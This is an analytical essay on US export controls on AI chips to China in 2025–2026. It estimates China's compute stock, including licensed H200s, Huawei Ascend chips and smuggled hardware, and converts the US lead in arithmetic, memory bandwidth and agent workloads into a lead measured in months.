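In January 2026 the government began allowing the H200 as well, this time with limits on both arithmetic and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials now decide licence applications for these chips case by case, whereas before they refused them by default. The H200 is below both limits, and the B200 is above both. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that China will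 receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment.

The H200 adds much more to China's training capacity than to its inference capacity, because it has 6.7 times the arithmetic throughput of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth and about 1.5 times the memory.

US approval of AI chip sales to China did not quickly lead to deliveries. The US government approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But the Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that firms with permission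 to buy up to 75,000 chips each had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion can't have paid for all 600,000, because that would be $4,000 per chip, and an H100 originally sold for about $44,000. At an assumed price of $25,000, it would have paid for 96,000.

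On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A forecaster in December 2026 should therefore add roughly 100,000 H200s to China's stock, rather than the 879,000 chips that the licences allowed.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few for a frontier developer. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express'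 *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Rented chips must have mattered to companies like his, but a count of the chips inside China leaves them out.

### The chips China has

Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the export controls. Its share has since fallen below 60%, and Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Counting units overstates the Chinese makers' position because their chips are weaker. The 1.65 million chips would have equaled 630,000 H100s if all had been Ascend 910Bs, an older Huawei chip with about 38% of an H100's arithmetic throughput, or 1.25 million if all had been 910Cs.

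On paper, the 910C has 76% of the H100's arithmetic throughput and 96% of its memory bandwidth. Under the roofline model, its performance should therefore be between 76% and 96% of the H100's. In inference tests by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 and V3 models, it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Software probably explains much of the shortfall. Epoch AI reported in July 2025 that developers found CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, unstable and poorly documented. It also reported that Huawei was sending engineers to large customers to help them move their code.

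Software problems are more damaging in training than in inference, because one crash can stop thousands of chips. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei trained some models on its Ascend chips, but the runs it disclosed used only several thousand chips.

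Huawei has also begun to design separate chips for the two phases of inference. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT, for decode and training. Both would have the same arithmetic speed, but the 950PR would have a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT 4.0. The 950PR makes sensible use of scarce memory, because prefill can keep the arithmetic units busy with half the bandwidth of a 910C, but it would be a poor chip for generating rollouts.

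Memory is scarce in China partly because the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13% elsewhere. Epoch AI thought that at those rates Chinese chips might catch up in the next generation, but it named the HBM controls as an obstacle.

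China's other limit is chip production. SMIC makes most of Huawei's processors, and reportedly less than half of what it produced at the relevant size worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. After the controls began, front companies also obtained more than two million Ascend 910B processor dies for Huawei from TSMC, without TSMC's knowledge. Each 910C uses two of these dies, so they would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents. TSMC stopped the shipments, so Huawei can't get more dies from it this way. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, expected Huawei's next chip to be a step backwards for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

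Smugglers supplied a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics give some idea of smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

DeepSeek's use of these chips is hard to establish. By mid-2025 it had trained its language models on Nvidia chips, and its only known results with Ascend were the inference tests. Social media posts claimed that it had trained a model called R2 on 910Bs, but Epoch AI described this as unconfirmed. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Ascend chips without completing a successful run, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for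 inference. That division would match ByteDance's and Tencent's plans, but DeepSeek did not confirm the report.

American officials have also claimed that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Indian Express reports that a study found evidence for this in numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. Even if the study is right, such patterns can identify only the type of chip, not whether a developer used chips smuggled into China or rented them abroad, which was legal in many cases before November 2026.

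### The ratio of total compute, and two others

The usual estimate of the American compute lead is about five to one. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank briefing that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75% of the world's frontier AI compute and China 15%. A newer estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, puts China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) out of about 20 million worldwide.

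Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that five American cloud companies alone own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. If the American share is 75%, the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 5.4, with a range from 3.1 to 8.3. The newer estimate hardly changes the middle of the range but shows how wide the range is. Uncertainty about smuggling accounts for a good part of that width. If China's 2.8 million includes the median estimate for smuggled chips, using the low or high estimate instead would change the ratio to 6.2 or 4.0, respectively.

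The ratio for inference depends on the kind of inference. Memory bandwidth is the simplest measure. Suppose China has a million H20s, roughly the number SemiAnalysis estimates Nvidia made in 2024. They provide only 150,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic but 4 million terabytes per second of bandwidth. Suppose also that China's other chips have 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth per H100-equivalent, slightly less than an Ascend 910C, and that American chips have 3.5, like a B200. The H20s then provide about 5% of China's arithmetic and 27% of its bandwidth, and the American lead in bandwidth is only a factor of 3.6.

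Long agent tasks give the opposite result. In Li's index of inference performance, a unit of arithmetic in a Blackwell chip supports about 2.7 times as much agent work as a unit in the rest of the world's chip stock. The H20 also does better than the average older chip on these tasks because of its memory. With Kimi K2.6, eight H20s could hold 29 histories of 262,000 tokens, or 3.6 per chip, compared with about 30 for a GB300 in a rack. A million H20s would therefore be equivalent to about 120,000 GB300s. If H20s are counted at that rate, and Blackwell chips provide 60% of American arithmetic and 10% of China's, the United States leads in agent capacity by a factor of 7.7.

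| China's total compute, H100-equivalents | American lead in arithmetic | In memory bandwidth | In long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 8.3 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 2.8 million | 5.4 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 4.8 million | 3.1 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The shares of Blackwell chips and the mix of China's other chips are guesses. With half a million H20s instead of a million, the middle figure for bandwidth would be 4.1. But the order of the three columns is likely to hold as long as China has many H20s and few Blackwells. Whether a plain count of arithmetic overstates or understates the American lead in inference therefore depends on the workload. It overstates the lead for generating moderately long answers in small batches, and understates it for agents with very long histories, which benefit from racks of linked chips that China can't legally buy.

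Comparing developers also requires estimating each one's share of its country's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. No comparable figure exists for the largest Chinese developer, but the chip licences suggest what its share might be. Tencent's licences covered 150,000 chips, or 17% of all those approved, while Alibaba's covered 9% and Baidu's 5%. If the largest Chinese developer has 20% of the country's compute, it has 560,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI has 3.1 times as much. That ratio would be 4.8 with the low estimate for China and 1.8 with the high one.

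### Whether China's mix of chips is a limit

The two-pool model measures a fleet by its inference output, so the starting ratio for China is the memory bandwidth ratio of 3.6. H20s make up 27% of China's fleet by memory bandwidth. A million Ascend 910Cs would make up another 22%, putting about half the fleet in the inference-suited pool.

The training rate, e, is about 0.12 for the H20. The 910C's specifications imply 0.8, but developers' reluctance to train on it suggests a much lower figure. If the 910C's rate is 0.5, the average for the whole pool is about 0.3.

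China then loses nothing as long as inference is at least half of the work its developers want to do. At OpenAI, serving customers alone passed that share in 2025. If inference is a third of the work, roughly the share that serving took at Anthropic in early 2026, China's output falls to 85% and the American lead rises from 3.6 to 4.2. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips China has. The loss should disappear as rollouts and agents take up more of the work.

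A large pre-training run is the exception, because it depends on how many well-connected general chips one developer can gather, so even modest deliveries of the H200 matter. At 23% utilisation, 10,000 H200s can do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Qwen3-Max and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The chips that several Chinese companies received in 2026 would be enough for a run somewhat larger than Qwen3-Max's, but not for one the size of GPT-5's in 100 days.

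### Months, and the measured gap

The formula from the previous section converts each ratio into months. The next table uses three yearly growth rates for China's effective compute: fivefold from more chips alone, 15-fold from more chips and better methods, and 80-fold based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's median catch-up rate.

| American lead used | Fivefold growth, months | 15-fold growth | 80-fold growth |
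|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (OpenAI and the largest Chinese developer) | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 3.6 (memory bandwidth) | 9.6 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 5.4 (arithmetic) | 12.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| 7.7 (long agent tasks) | 15.2 | 9.0 | 5.6 |

The estimates range from 3 to 15 months. The middle column is probably the most reasonable for a follower that makes some discoveries and copies others, and it ranges from 5 to 9 months. The uncertainty in China's total would widen the overall range.

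Every model that has led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 came from an American developer. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The comparison includes models released up to December 2025.

One pair of models shows how rough such a measurement is. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released in July 2025, scored 145.3 on the index. The earliest American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the gap is seven months counted from the announcement and three from the release. The Qwen score also has an uncertainty of about three points either way. The best American score rose by about a point a month during 2025, so an error of that size could shift the estimated gap by about three months. The gap did not close steadily after that. DeepSeek-V3.2, released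 in December 2025, scored 144.6, still below o3.

The measured average gap of seven months falls well within the table's estimates, but this is weak evidence for them, since almost any gap from three months to more than a year would have matched some cell. The match also doesn't support using separate ratios for separate kinds of work, because the closest estimate, 7.5 months, comes from the simplest method, which uses only the arithmetic ratio and 15-fold growth.

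The growth rates are not independent of the gap either. The models behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's catch-up rates probably include many of the Chinese models whose delay the formula is supposed to predict, so a calculation that uses one of those rates partly assumes its result.

Causes other than compute could also produce the seven-month gap. Chinese developers distil American models, which shortens the gap. American developers sometimes hold models back before release, which makes the measured gap shorter than the real one. Talent may matter too. TIME cites a Stanford analysis in which more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China to study or work. A single comparison between two countries can't separate these causes from compute.

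A better test would be to predict how the gap changes when the ratio changes, but even that is difficult with this index. If the American lead in arithmetic doubled, the formula at 15-fold growth would add about three months to the predicted gap, which is no more than the uncertainty in a single score.

### The dispute over export controls

Somala argued in *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest post for ChinaTalk, that the export controls targeted the wrong thing. He said that reasoning models, agents and automated research had made inference a main source of progress, so selling China a chip with high memory bandwidth helped it develop better models as well as serve customers. Lin and Heim at RAND also argued that year that the controls should take more account of inference. Later measurements of reinforcement learning support the claim that inference matters for developing models, since generating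 rollouts can take about 80% of the chip time.

He also argued that China had a lot of idle computing power. Many firms bought chips in 2023 to build their own language models and then gave up. Their clusters are often small and far apart, but still usable for inference. This part of his argument has also held up, because such clusters can generate rollouts.

His estimate of China's total inference capacity is much weaker. He wrote that if China had a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. The 30 is close to his figure for how much cheaper DeepSeek's R1 was to run than OpenAI's o1, but that figure compares two models rather than the two countries. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could adopt them. One of those methods weakens the case for the H20 because it shrinks the KV cache by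 more than 90%, which makes decode depend more on arithmetic throughput, and the H20 has little of it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was also worried about training. In a statement quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, it claimed that Tencent had put H20s into a site where it trained a large model, and that this very probably broke the supercomputer rules already in force. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, Moolenaar made a similar claim about Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a model that needed more than 200 quadrillion operations per second. About 1,350 H20s would provide that much computing power. The H20 is slow for training, but a company that can't get a better chip may still use it.

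Moolenaar wanted the government to compare exported chips with the best that China can make in quantity, rather than with the best American chips. He wrote that the H20 was well ahead of Huawei's chips, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. The H20 does have a quarter more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, but the 910C is five times as fast at arithmetic. His proposed standard would therefore need separate limits for memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed, much like those the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted for the H200, though he opposed that sale as well.

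Nvidia has consistently said that the controls do more harm than good. In January 2025 it wrote that wider restrictions "would do nothing to enhance US security", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chips out of China helped Chinese chipmakers. Kessler defended the H200 rule on similar grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

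Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, but its market share has indeed fallen, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 suggests that it too sees imports as a threat to domestic chipmakers. Yet Chinese developers still seek out American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, at considerable risk and expense, which they would hardly do if domestic chips were an adequate substitute. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* finds that domestic chips have begun to compete in inference but still fall short in training.

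The formula implies that the H200 decision matters less than either side thinks. If China admitted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the American lead in arithmetic would fall from 5.4 times to 4.4 times, which shortens the lead by about 0.9 months at 15-fold growth a year. Delivering all 879,000 approved chips would shorten it by 1.2 months. Some companies would be affected more. Tencent's 150,000 chips would add more than a quarter to the compute of a developer with 560,000 H100-equivalents, and they would suit large training runs, where Chinese companies are shortest of hardware.

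Most forecasts that America will keep its lead do not depend on the H200. In 2025, Epoch AI expected China to remain at least one hardware generation behind, and at a substantial disadvantage in scaling, for the rest of the decade unless controls eroded or several technical problems were solved in record time. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes a single Chinese project with 10% of the world's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that this would take about 70% of China's current AI compute. China's compute is far less concentrated than that, so this assumption favors China. If China did concentrate its chips that way, it would change the compute ratio between the leading American and Chinese projects far more than any of the H200 sales approved so far.
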